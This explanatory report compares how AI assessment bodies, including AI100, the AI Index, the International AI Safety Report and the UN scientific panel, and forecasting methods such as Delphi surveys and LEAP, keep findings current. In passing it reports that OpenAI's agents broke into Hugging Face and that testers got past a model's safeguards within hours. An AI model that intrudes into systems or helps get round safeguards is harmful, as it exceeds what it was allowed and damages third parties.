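| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 8 (2) | 30 (18) | 18 |
| Large permanent training scheme | 10 (10) | 10 (4) | 12 (0) | 10 |
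| Small scheme that grows if the gap widens | 2 (2) | 6 (0) | 16 (4) | 4 |

The small scheme is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than 4 worse than the best. A real analysis might cover thousands of futures. None has to be defined in terms of a particular AI model, so a new release may make one future more likely without invalidating the comparison. The method only works if someone can estimate the costs, and it offers no protection against a future that nobody included.

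The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recommends pairing scenarios with specific, quantified projections. Decision-makers need numbers, but the numbers go out of date first. CFG's background material, from about mid-2025, compares the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o and cites 400 million weekly ChatGPT users and a time horizon that doubles every seven months. Anyone using the material now has to check each of these details. CFG also argues that if freely downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones, attackers may gain the same tools as defenders. That argument has lasted better, and it doesn't depend on any particular model.

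Naming a benchmark score in a rule is riskier, because the score can change while the models stay the same. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath would probably have raised a result of 25% to about 44%. A law that imposed extra duties on models scoring above 40% would then have applied to a model that had not improved.

### Rewriting a finding so that it lasts

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "GPT-5.6 is a security risk, because testers got past its safeguards within hours." This was worth telling people in July 2026, but it loses most of its value once OpenAI fixes the problem or replaces the model. To rewrite it, the author has to ask what readers should do differently as a result. Here, they should avoid relying on a developer's safeguards for protection. One case is enough to support that advice, though it would not show that every model's safeguards fail.

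| Part | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Finding | Safeguards on leading models may fail, so plans to defend public networks should not depend on them. |
| Indicator | Hours that expert testers need to find a general-purpose way past the safeguards of a leading model |
| Latest value | Within hours (GPT-5.6, July 2026, before release; OpenAI says it dealt with the problem) |
| Next check | Each major release |
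| Reconsider the finding if | Testers fail to get past the safeguards of three leading models in a row, after 200 hours on each |

The model's name now appears only beside the latest value, where staff can replace it without convening the panel. Three models and 200 hours are illustrative figures. A body should set its own figures before it sees the next result, so that nobody can adjust the test to protect the existing conclusion.

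## Fixed-cycle reports and the updates added to them

Most assessment bodies produce periodic assessments, which are full reports published at fixed intervals. These update every finding on the same schedule, whether it changes in weeks or in decades. Fixed dates make the reports easier to fund and staff, and governments can plan meetings around them. The best-known bodies publish every one to eight years, and several have added shorter reports between editions.

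### The climate panel's long cycle

People who want a global scientific body for AI often ask for "an IPCC for AI". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, relies on volunteer scientists to review published research and does no research of its own. The volunteers write assessments for governments in cycles of roughly five to eight years.

In the latest completed cycle of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 234 authors wrote the volume on physical science. It covered papers accepted by journals by 31 January 2021 and came out that August, almost eight years after the previous volume. The lag from cutoff to publication was about six months. Over a cycle of that length, the evidence in the latest volume is on average nearly four and a half years old when someone reads it, and halving the lag would reduce that by only three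 months. The delay is tolerable in climate science because the Earth is warming by about 0.2°C a decade, so the warming figure in an eight-year-old report is less than 0.2°C too low.

When governments need something sooner, the IPCC writes a special report on a narrower subject. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments asked for one on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC published it in October 2018, in time for a review of national efforts that December, as governments had wanted. The work took 34 months from request to publication, which would be far too slow for a question about AI models.

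### Stanford's five-year study

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, plans to report every five years for at least a century. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, led an earlier study of AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, the earlier study's questions proved too large for a single study, so he proposed a permanent one, which Stanford accepted in 2014. He and his wife, Mary, funded it with a gift, according to the French AI news site ActuIA.

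A standing committee sets the questions and recruits a new panel of experts for each edition. The first report, in September 2016, covered eight areas of city life that AI was starting to affect. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes that report as a catalyst for public conversation about how to shape the technology. A five-year cycle can meet that modest aim.

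*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, the second AI100 report, came out on 16 September 2021, a little over two years after the AI100 committee defined the panel's task and about ten months after the panel started work. The preface explains that the committee responded to feedback on the first report by holding two workshops in 2019, chosen from more than 100 proposals. It defined the panel's task that summer. The 17 panellists started in autumn 2020, during the pandemic, and could not meet in person.

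Midway through those two years, OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model to attract wide attention for its writing. The panel could cover it because the committee had asked broad questions such as "What are the most important advances in AI?" If the committee had asked in 2019 about the leading models of the day, the panel would have spent much of its time on outdated systems.

### What the 2021 panel caught and missed

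The panel knew about the technology that would dominate the next five years. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* reported that several language models could produce text "often indistinguishable from human-generated text", including news stories, poems and computer code. It printed pictures that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had drawn on request, including a stained-glass window with a blue strawberry. It also warned that people were using deepfakes, realistic faked images and videos, for sexual abuse and identity theft.

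The AI100 report was less accurate about how useful these systems would become. The panel wrote that language models lacked deep understanding of the text they processed, "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications". Its list of current uses began with machine translation and ended with writing aids and chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later, and AI100 did not publish an edition that took account of it for almost four more years.

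The 2021 panel's most instructive mistake was about the cause of progress. In AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, the panel noted that performance seemed to improve along a regular curve as developers used more data and larger models. But it added that many researchers expected major advances to require systems that could transfer what they learned from one task to another. The panel thought that doing this robustly would probably require combining formal logic with statistics. Its successors in 2026 attributed the main advances since then to scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power. The 2021 panel therefore had the crucial evidence but gave more weight to a rival idea. More frequent reports would not have prevented that mistake, though they would have let someone correct it sooner.

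Its list of open challenges also went out of date quickly. One was to build a system that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing proofs that a computer could check. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, though with proofs in ordinary prose. According to a footnote, AI could not yet find an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way people could understand. The 2026 panel lists mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming.

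Other parts lasted well. The panel pointed out that models with superhuman scores on question-answering tests were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions and did much worse on questions that people naturally ask. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar warning about benchmarks in 2025. The panel also recorded that optimistic predictions made five years earlier about self-driving cars had failed. Experts had overestimated progress on cars and then underestimated it on language models, so a reader could not have corrected for their errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

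### The November 2026 report

AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel of twelve. The last of the report's twelve takeaways includes the warning "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

The findings give a rough limit on the lag between the evidence cut-off and publication. The panel wrote that the chip maker Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. Nobody could have calculated that before the year ended, so the panel was still taking in evidence in 2026 and the lag was at most about ten months. The five-year interval between reports matters far more. Even with no lag, readers between now and 2031 would on average be using evidence two and a half years old.

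Two of the takeaways can be checked against events that autumn. The full list is in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One of the two describes cybersecurity as "a possible area in which powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". In July, AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the breach in September, seven weeks before the AI100 report came out. The AI100 panel may have meant harm on a larger scale, but "might" understated what AI systems had already done.

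Another takeaway is that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI. A week before publication, Americans voted on 41 local and state measures about data centres and, Constantin reports, rejected the data centres in 40 of them. The votes support the panel's observation that opposition to data centres was growing. They also gave the public some say over where companies build data centres, but none over what companies train in them, so the takeaway mostly holds.

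The panel concluded that scaling was getting harder because developers were running short of new high-quality data and affordable computing power, and that progress would increasingly come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. This was sound, but late for anyone who followed faster publications. Thirteen months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that recent gains had come mostly without larger training runs. AI100 adds a longer view of the same change, which may help a university plan its research but probably came too late to influence a company's next model.

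The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its economic effects did not show up in national statistics or company returns. The word "yet" ties this finding to the time of writing, so a reader in 2029 will need to look up newer figures. The panel could have helped by naming the statistic to check and the level that would change its conclusion.

### What twelve standing questions add

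The standing committee introduced twelve standing questions with the 2021 edition so that later panels could answer them again. AI100 credits Horvitz with the idea that it takes at least two points to define a line. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) explains that the 2021 panel also answered two questions that came from the workshops, which left room for current topics. The 2026 report answered all twelve standing questions a second time.

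In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the 2021 panel classed all the leading applications as narrow, meaning each was good only at specific tasks. It also identified transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, as a promising route to more general systems. In 2026 Wooldridge said that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" in five years. Because both panels were asked the same question, readers can see which judgement changed and what the earlier panel had already noticed.

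The first edition has no such counterpart. It concentrated on North American cities and left out military uses. The 2021 edition treated military AI as a case study, and by 2026 the subject had its own takeaway. Differences in the space each edition gave the subject therefore reflect changes in the reports' scope as well as changes in the world. To help readers with this comparison, the 2021 panel added notes to the 2016 report on what had changed and what had stayed the same.

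Standing questions make answers easier to compare, but the answers are still prose written by different people. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, sat on both the 2021 and 2026 panels, but many of the other members were replaced. A more pessimistic answer in 2031 could mean that AI had become more dangerous or that the new panellists worried more. A body that copies the method could ask each new panel to mark its predecessor's main answers as still right, outdated by later events or wrong when written, and to give its reasons. The last two need to be kept separate because only an answer that was wrong when written is evidence of poor judgement.

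The questions can also become outdated. A question such as "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?" will probably still make sense in 2071, but the committee could not have known in 2019 that control over computing power would become a leading concern. The questions were still broad enough for the 2026 panel to devote a takeaway to the few American and Chinese organisations that develop the leading models, but broad wording also makes comparisons between reports less exact.

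### The AI Index: the same measures every year

People involved in AI100 also created the AI Index, a more frequent companion report that has come out every year since 2017. AI100's standing committee drew on the Index when it set the 2021 panel's task.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published the ninth edition of its AI Index on 13 April 2026 (Stanford HAI, *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report*, 2026). The report is 423 pages long (SRI, 2026) and has nine chapters, covering subjects from research and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion (Stanford HAI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, 2026). A steering committee oversees the work.

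A fixed-cycle report contains data of different ages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks models as of March 2026 in its technical chapter, so those figures were two to six weeks old at publication. Its investment totals cover 2025 and include deals made up to fifteen months before publication. A single cut-off date on the cover would hide this difference, so a body that reports several kinds of data should print a date beside each.

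The March ranking put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. American and Chinese models had changed places several times since early 2025, so the leader could easily change again before the next edition. The Index's headline was that the gap had stayed in single digits for a year, which was a sensible choice for a report that people would use until 2027.

Annual reports suit questions about trends, such as how adoption or investment differs between countries, but they depend on the measures staying sound. The same chapter cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. The Index also leaves much of the interpretation to its readers. Its co-chairs, Ray Perrault and Yolanda Gil, wrote that the data "does not point in a single direction". That is fair, but a minister deciding what to do would need a body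 that weighs the evidence and reaches a judgement.

### The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report reviews the science on the risks of general-purpose AI. The project began after the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (Wiggin, *International AI Safety Report published*, 2026). Governments wanted a shared account of the science before they met again, and the report's publication dates have matched their summit schedule. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before one in New Delhi.

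The panel that advises Bengio, the chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, includes representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They gave technical feedback and endorsed no particular policy. Their involvement gives the report wide standing but also means that many people have to read each draft.

The first full edition came out about fourteen months after the summit that commissioned it, and parts of it were immediately out of date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new at the time, and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described them as unremarkable tools that millions of people used every day. The group concluded that a single annual report could not keep pace with the field. They started publishing Key Updates between editions to give policymakers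 timely evidence while keeping the main report's standards and international backing.

#### What the updates covered

The first Key Update, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. Besides the benchmark results, Bengio and colleagues described a change in how companies handled dangerous knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make chemical, biological or other weapons of mass destruction, though none had proved that its models were dangerous. This may have been the most useful item in the update for legislators, because it showed that companies were already acting on weak evidence.

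The update also gave early warning of the risk from hacking. Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which leading models' success rate at writing working attacks on known software flaws rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025. They also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found 22 previously unknown flaws, compared with seven for the earlier GPT-4.1. They considered the overall effect unclear because defenders could use the same abilities. Nine months after the update, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The update did not predict the breach, but governments that had read it had reason to prepare for something similar.

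The first update was faster to produce partly because it covered fewer subjects. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's article on it does not discuss privacy, copyright or environmental harm, all of which the January report had covered, and it mentions employment only briefly. These omissions are reasonable because none of these subjects depends on the latest model in the way that hacking does. However, readers could wrongly assume that the team had checked these subjects and found no change. A one-line list of the chapters the team had not reviewed would prevent that.

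The second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025. It covered developers' technical safeguards and risk management, complementing the first update's coverage of AI capabilities.

#### Why the timing limited their value

The updates came close together, late in the cycle. The first came out more than eight months after the previous full edition, the second six weeks later, and the next full edition about ten weeks after that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025, almost five months before the first update reported it.

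The two updates covered different subjects, so each subject got only one revision during the year. The November update lowered the average age of the evidence on safeguards by less than two months, whereas an update at the halfway point would have lowered it by three. The team could have gained more from the same amount of writing by publishing one update in May and the other in September.

It may have had little choice. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, who wrote the October article with Bengio, were also the lead writers of the 2026 edition and had to prepare it at the same time. Any body that adds updates to an annual report will face the same conflict, because the people best able to write the updates are usually busy with the report. The body can recruit a separate small team, which costs money and risks contradicting the main text, or accept a shorter annual edition. Writing each update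 as a finished chapter of the next edition would reduce the extra work, provided that someone checks it again before the full report is published.

### The UN panel and its first brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task but a wider membership and a broader subject. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It may also write thematic briefs on issues of concern when it considers them necessary, and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate excludes military AI.

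Recruiting the members took longer than writing their preliminary report. The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, with a limit of two per country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members first met on 3 March, just over six months after the resolution, and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The members published their preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after that meeting.

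The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its preliminary report in four months, which is fast for forty people who had never worked together. Its task was to synthesise existing research without doing new studies, and it probably helped that Bengio had published the second safety report only a month before the panel met. Calling the report preliminary also lowered expectations, and the panel promised to deepen its evidence later. The report still covered seven areas, including human rights, culture and child safety as well as science and security. The panel released the executive summary in six languages and the full text in English and French.

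The Hugging Face breach happened the same month the report came out, so the report could not cover it. If the panel had been limited to annual reports, its first chance to assess the breach would have been the next report, due for a meeting in May 2027, at least nine months after the event. But the panel can also write briefs, and it published its first one, about the breach, on 21 September 2026.

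#### How fast the brief was

The brief took between seven and twelve weeks, depending on which date in July is counted as the start. It was an event-triggered brief, a short report that a body starts because of a particular event. The panel needed no new resolution to begin, whereas the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C started with a request from a conference of governments. A standing power to choose subjects may be the most useful thing founders can give a new body, because it requires no resources until the body uses it.

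The panel saved further time by issuing the brief as an "advance unedited version", a label the UN puts on documents it releases before editing is finished. Readers got the findings earlier, but in rougher wording. That trade-off makes sense for a brief on a recent incident, but less so for an annual report, which people may quote line by line in negotiations.

Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models before the brief came out. A company that used OpenAI's agents in July needed advice within hours or days, which the panel could not have provided. Legislators and regulators work more slowly, so an independent account is still useful to them after two or three months, especially if the only earlier accounts came from the companies involved.

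The United Nations describes the panel as an "early-warning system". Neither of its first two publications quite fits that description, since the report summarised existing research and the brief followed an event. To give early warning, the panel would have to start some briefs when it sees a worrying trend, before anyone has been harmed. It has the authority to do so, but it would also need people assigned to watch for such trends while the other members work on the annual report.

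One brief is not enough to show whether the panel can keep up this pace. Its members will be working on the May 2027 report over the winter, and another serious incident during those months would test whether they can produce a brief at the same time.

### Choosing an interval

An annual report, with the power to issue briefs between editions, is probably the best of these designs for most bodies that advise governments on AI. The annual edition gives the body a reason to reconsider every subject, including those that no incident has brought to its attention, and the briefs cover developments that cannot wait for the next edition. A five-year study is a sensible addition for funders who want to know how expert judgement has changed, but it should not be a government's main source on what AI can do.

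The table gives the size of each body, and its funding where known, because funding is harder to compare than the number of people. The lag is the time from the evidence cut-off to publication, except for the UN brief, where it is the time from the incident to publication.

| Design | Interval | Lag | Breadth | People and funding | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Five to eight years, with special reports | About 6 months for the 2021 physical-science volume | Climate science, impacts and responses | 234 volunteer authors for that volume | International targets, long-lived infrastructure |
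| AI100 | Five years | At most about 10 months in 2026 | AI and society, including military uses | 12 panellists in 2026; a gift from Eric and Mary Horvitz | Research priorities, university teaching |
| AI Index | One year | Two to six weeks for the 2026 model rankings, longer for annual data | Nine chapters of data | A steering committee at a Stanford institute | Annual budgets, comparisons between countries |
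| International AI Safety Report | One year, with two Key Updates in 2025 | Less than 2 months for the first edition | Risks of general-purpose AI | A writing team and advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | Safety laws, national risk planning |
| UN panel's annual report | One year | About 2 months or less in 2026 | Seven areas, excluding military AI | 40 members and a UN secretariat | International negotiations, policy in countries without their own experts |
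| UN panel's thematic briefs | When the panel sees a need | Seven to twelve weeks after the breach | One issue | The same members and secretariat | Legislative hearings, changes to rules after an incident |

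## Continuous scanning and repeated expert forecasts

The UN panel may write a brief whenever it sees a worrying trend, but someone has to watch for such trends. Foresight units do this all year round through horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of change. Some research groups also put the same forecasting questions to experts repeatedly, so that a change in the answers can serve as a warning. Neither activity has to wait for a publication date, so the evidence is only days or weeks old. However, both produce a constant stream of small changes, most of which mean nothing.

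### How horizon scanning works

A scanning team first divides up its sources. For AI, these might include research papers, developers' safety documents, incident databases, job advertisements and specialist newsletters. The list should also include a few from outside the field, since an insurer or a hospital may notice an effect before AI researchers do. Each scanner writes a short note on anything that looks new, giving the date, the original source and why it might matter. Software can help. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used text mining to find terms spreading quickly through scientific papers for its reports on weak signals in science and technology.

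The team then merges duplicate notes, traces each story to its origin and keeps only the items that would change something the body has already published. A new model would qualify if it did something the last report described as out of reach, but not if it only scored one point higher than its predecessor.

Analysts can rank the remaining items by scoring them. The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future uses a method called the Radical Technology Inquirer. In a 2018 study for the committee, Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi assessed 100 technologies, including several forms of AI, against 20 areas of society such as health care, passenger transport and the automation of work. A technology that could change many areas ranks above one that could change only one, and analysts can rescore the list as evidence arrives. The committee applied the method again in 2025 to humanoid robots, this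 time with help from AI.

Finally, the unit needs a rule for escalating an item to a fuller study. Suppose scanners rate each item from 1 to 5 for possible impact and for strength of evidence. Items rated at least 4 for impact and 3 for evidence go within a week to a specialist, who can ask for a brief. Items with high impact but weak evidence go on a watch list with a date for the next check. The two ratings should not be averaged, because a serious but poorly documented danger would then score about the same as a trivial but well-documented one.

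The October 2025 Key Update's finding on AI-written attacks against known software flaws would have scored 5 for impact and 4 for evidence, enough to pass and reach a specialist nine months before the Hugging Face breach.

A unit can test its scanning by picking ten developments that turned out to matter and finding the date a scanner first logged each one. The test only works if the unit keeps the notes it rejected.

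### Delphi surveys

A Delphi survey collects judgements from a wider group than a few staff members, whose ratings depend on what they happen to know. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the organisers report the median and spread of the answers. Anonymity helps prevent senior figures from dominating and makes it easier for experts to change their answers.

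In the first Delphi experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest after five questionnaires. People can converge on a wrong number, but Gene Rowe and George Wright found in a 1999 review that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pooling of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equally accurate in another two.

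Each round of a traditional Delphi survey takes weeks, and experts drop out between rounds. In 2006, Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described a version without rounds, the real-time Delphi, which uses a single online questionnaire that stays open. Participants see the group's current median and reasons as soon as they answer, and they can return to revise their answers. The software prompts people with outlying answers to explain them. A foresight body could keep such a survey open through several model releases and check the results whenever it needed them.

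The best comparison comes from a randomised medical trial published in 2023, in which Quirke and colleagues asked 222 parents, clinicians and researchers which outcomes matter most in treating newborns with a type of brain disorder.

| | Three rounds | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 54% | 83% |
| Time to completion | Longer | Shorter |
| Response to feedback | More people changed their scores | Most people kept their first scores |

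The two groups set different priorities for 26 of the 92 outcomes, so a body should use the same method in every edition. Among participants who revised their scores in the real-time survey, those who joined late tended to finish closer to the group average than those who joined early. Real-time surveys don't always reduce drop-out. In a smaller comparison from 2010, for example, Monica Geist got better participation from a postal paper survey than from a real-time online one. These results don't show which method forecasts better, because priorities have no correct answer to check against.

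### A standing panel on AI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks its members for forecasts that can later be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

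The surveys are nominally monthly, but the eighth closed in May 2026, eleven months after the launch. Publication adds a further delay. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), that survey closed on 15 September 2025 and the results came out on 10 November, eight weeks later.

For events, panellists give a probability, p. Researchers usually score these answers with the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For quantities, panellists give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The standard score for these answers penalises errors more heavily on the side the panellist considered less likely. For example, each unit of error counts three times as much if the outcome falls below the panellist's 25% value as it does if the outcome falls above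 it.

Some questions have no outside measure, so the panel's own answers will settle them. One asked what panellists would say in 2030 about whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people had to choose among three scenarios and could not reject them all. Critics also noted that the institute had reported guesses about fellow panellists' opinions as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. The institute revised the report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

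#### The June 2026 timelines

The most frequently quoted LEAP figures, 2050 and 2047, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey question was narrower than the headline suggests. It asked when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.

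The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065 and suggests a date in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but telling a minister that "experts expect it by 2050" would overstate the experts' confidence.

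A median also doesn't show how much experts differ. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

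### How forecasters have done on AI

AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, 14 years before the date in the question. Formal validation could take several years, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one in 2026, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

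Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Forecasts from a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 were more accurate. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median answers. The table shows accurate forecasts, overestimates and underestimates, with Brier scores for the events.

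| Question | Forecast | Result | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold standard at the 2025 maths olympiad? | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes | Brier 0.95 and 0.84 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026? | 5% | Apparently yes, not yet formally validated | Brier 0.90 if the solution holds | Alexander |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025? | 30% | Yes | Brier 0.49 | Epoch AI |
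| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk rating to "medium" in 2025? | 60% | Yes | Brier 0.16 | Epoch AI |
| Top score on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Epoch AI |
| Top FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 point | Epoch AI |
| Top SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Nearly half too low | Epoch AI |
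| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Three times too high | Epoch AI |

One event that happens after forecasters gave it a 5% chance proves little, since such events should happen one time in 20, and people write about surprises more than successes. But the large misses on AI capability are mostly in the same direction. Outside AI, forecasting crowds have a decent record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

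Todd scores his own answers as a LEAP panellist and gives two reasons why he and others underestimated AI progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so many forecasts fell between that pace and the older, slower trend. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By his account, AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

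Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, described a very fast path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the overestimate is much larger. He compares the task lengths that benchmark trends imply, at 80% reliability, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the benchmark figures 33 and 41 times too long. Because he compares tidy test problems with messy projects, his results are better evidence of the gap between test performance and real work than of how fast either is improving. A body that forecasts test scores should therefore ask a separate question about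 useful work.

The revenue question shows why forecasting questions need current baseline figures. It gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included OpenAI data from August 2024, but the true figure for December was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure made the forecasts worse, though Epoch AI estimates that people who expected revenue to double or triple would still have guessed too low with the correct one, reaching about $19 billion at most.

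The other lesson is that a forecasting question should specify the version of the test and what happens if the test changes. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was clearly too low, since the top score had already reached 40% a year earlier. He then puts the score at 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the test in between, and 40% on the old version corresponds to perhaps 60% to 70% on the new one, so part of the apparent leap came from the correction.

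### Whether frequent revisions help

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied how forecasters updated their predictions in a four-year geopolitical tournament with more than 400,000 forecasts. In their 2020 paper, the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while weak ones either kept their first answer or made rare, large changes. This suggests that a foresight body should be suspicious of a large change in a forecast after a single news story. Telling an average panel to update weekly may not make it more accurate, however, because the good forecasters also read more.

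Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how the company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. Futures traders increasingly bet that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates, but it kept raising them.

AI forecasters tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individuals who have published several dates for artificial general intelligence. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. These reversals may be reasonable responses to real news, but if ten people revise their forecasts after reading the same announcement, the ten revisions provide little more information than one.

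In 2021, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test that distinguishes overreaction from learning. It compares two amounts calculated from a forecaster's successive probabilities for one event, p₀ to p_T. The first is movement, the sum of the squared changes, Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)². The second is the fall in uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T). For a forecaster who uses information correctly, the two are equal on average. If movement is larger on average, the forecaster overreacts, and if it is smaller, the forecaster reacts too little.

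Suppose a panel's probability goes from 30% to 60%, 35%, 60% and 40% over five months. The squared changes add up to about 0.26, yet uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has risen slightly from 0.21 to 0.24. A single question can show this pattern by chance. If the average over 30 questions shows it too, the panel is following headlines, and the body should publish quarterly averages instead of monthly figures.

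A panel's average can also shift because different people answered. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* points out, an aggregate can hide this, so a body should compare only the answers of people who took part both times. LEAP did this for a question about AI's overall impact by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

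Those percentages imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. With about 200 experts, the standard error of the average is 0.9/√200, or about 0.06, so the rise in their average forecast is about three times what chance alone would typically produce. The panel's overall view had therefore changed, though by much less than the views of many individual experts.

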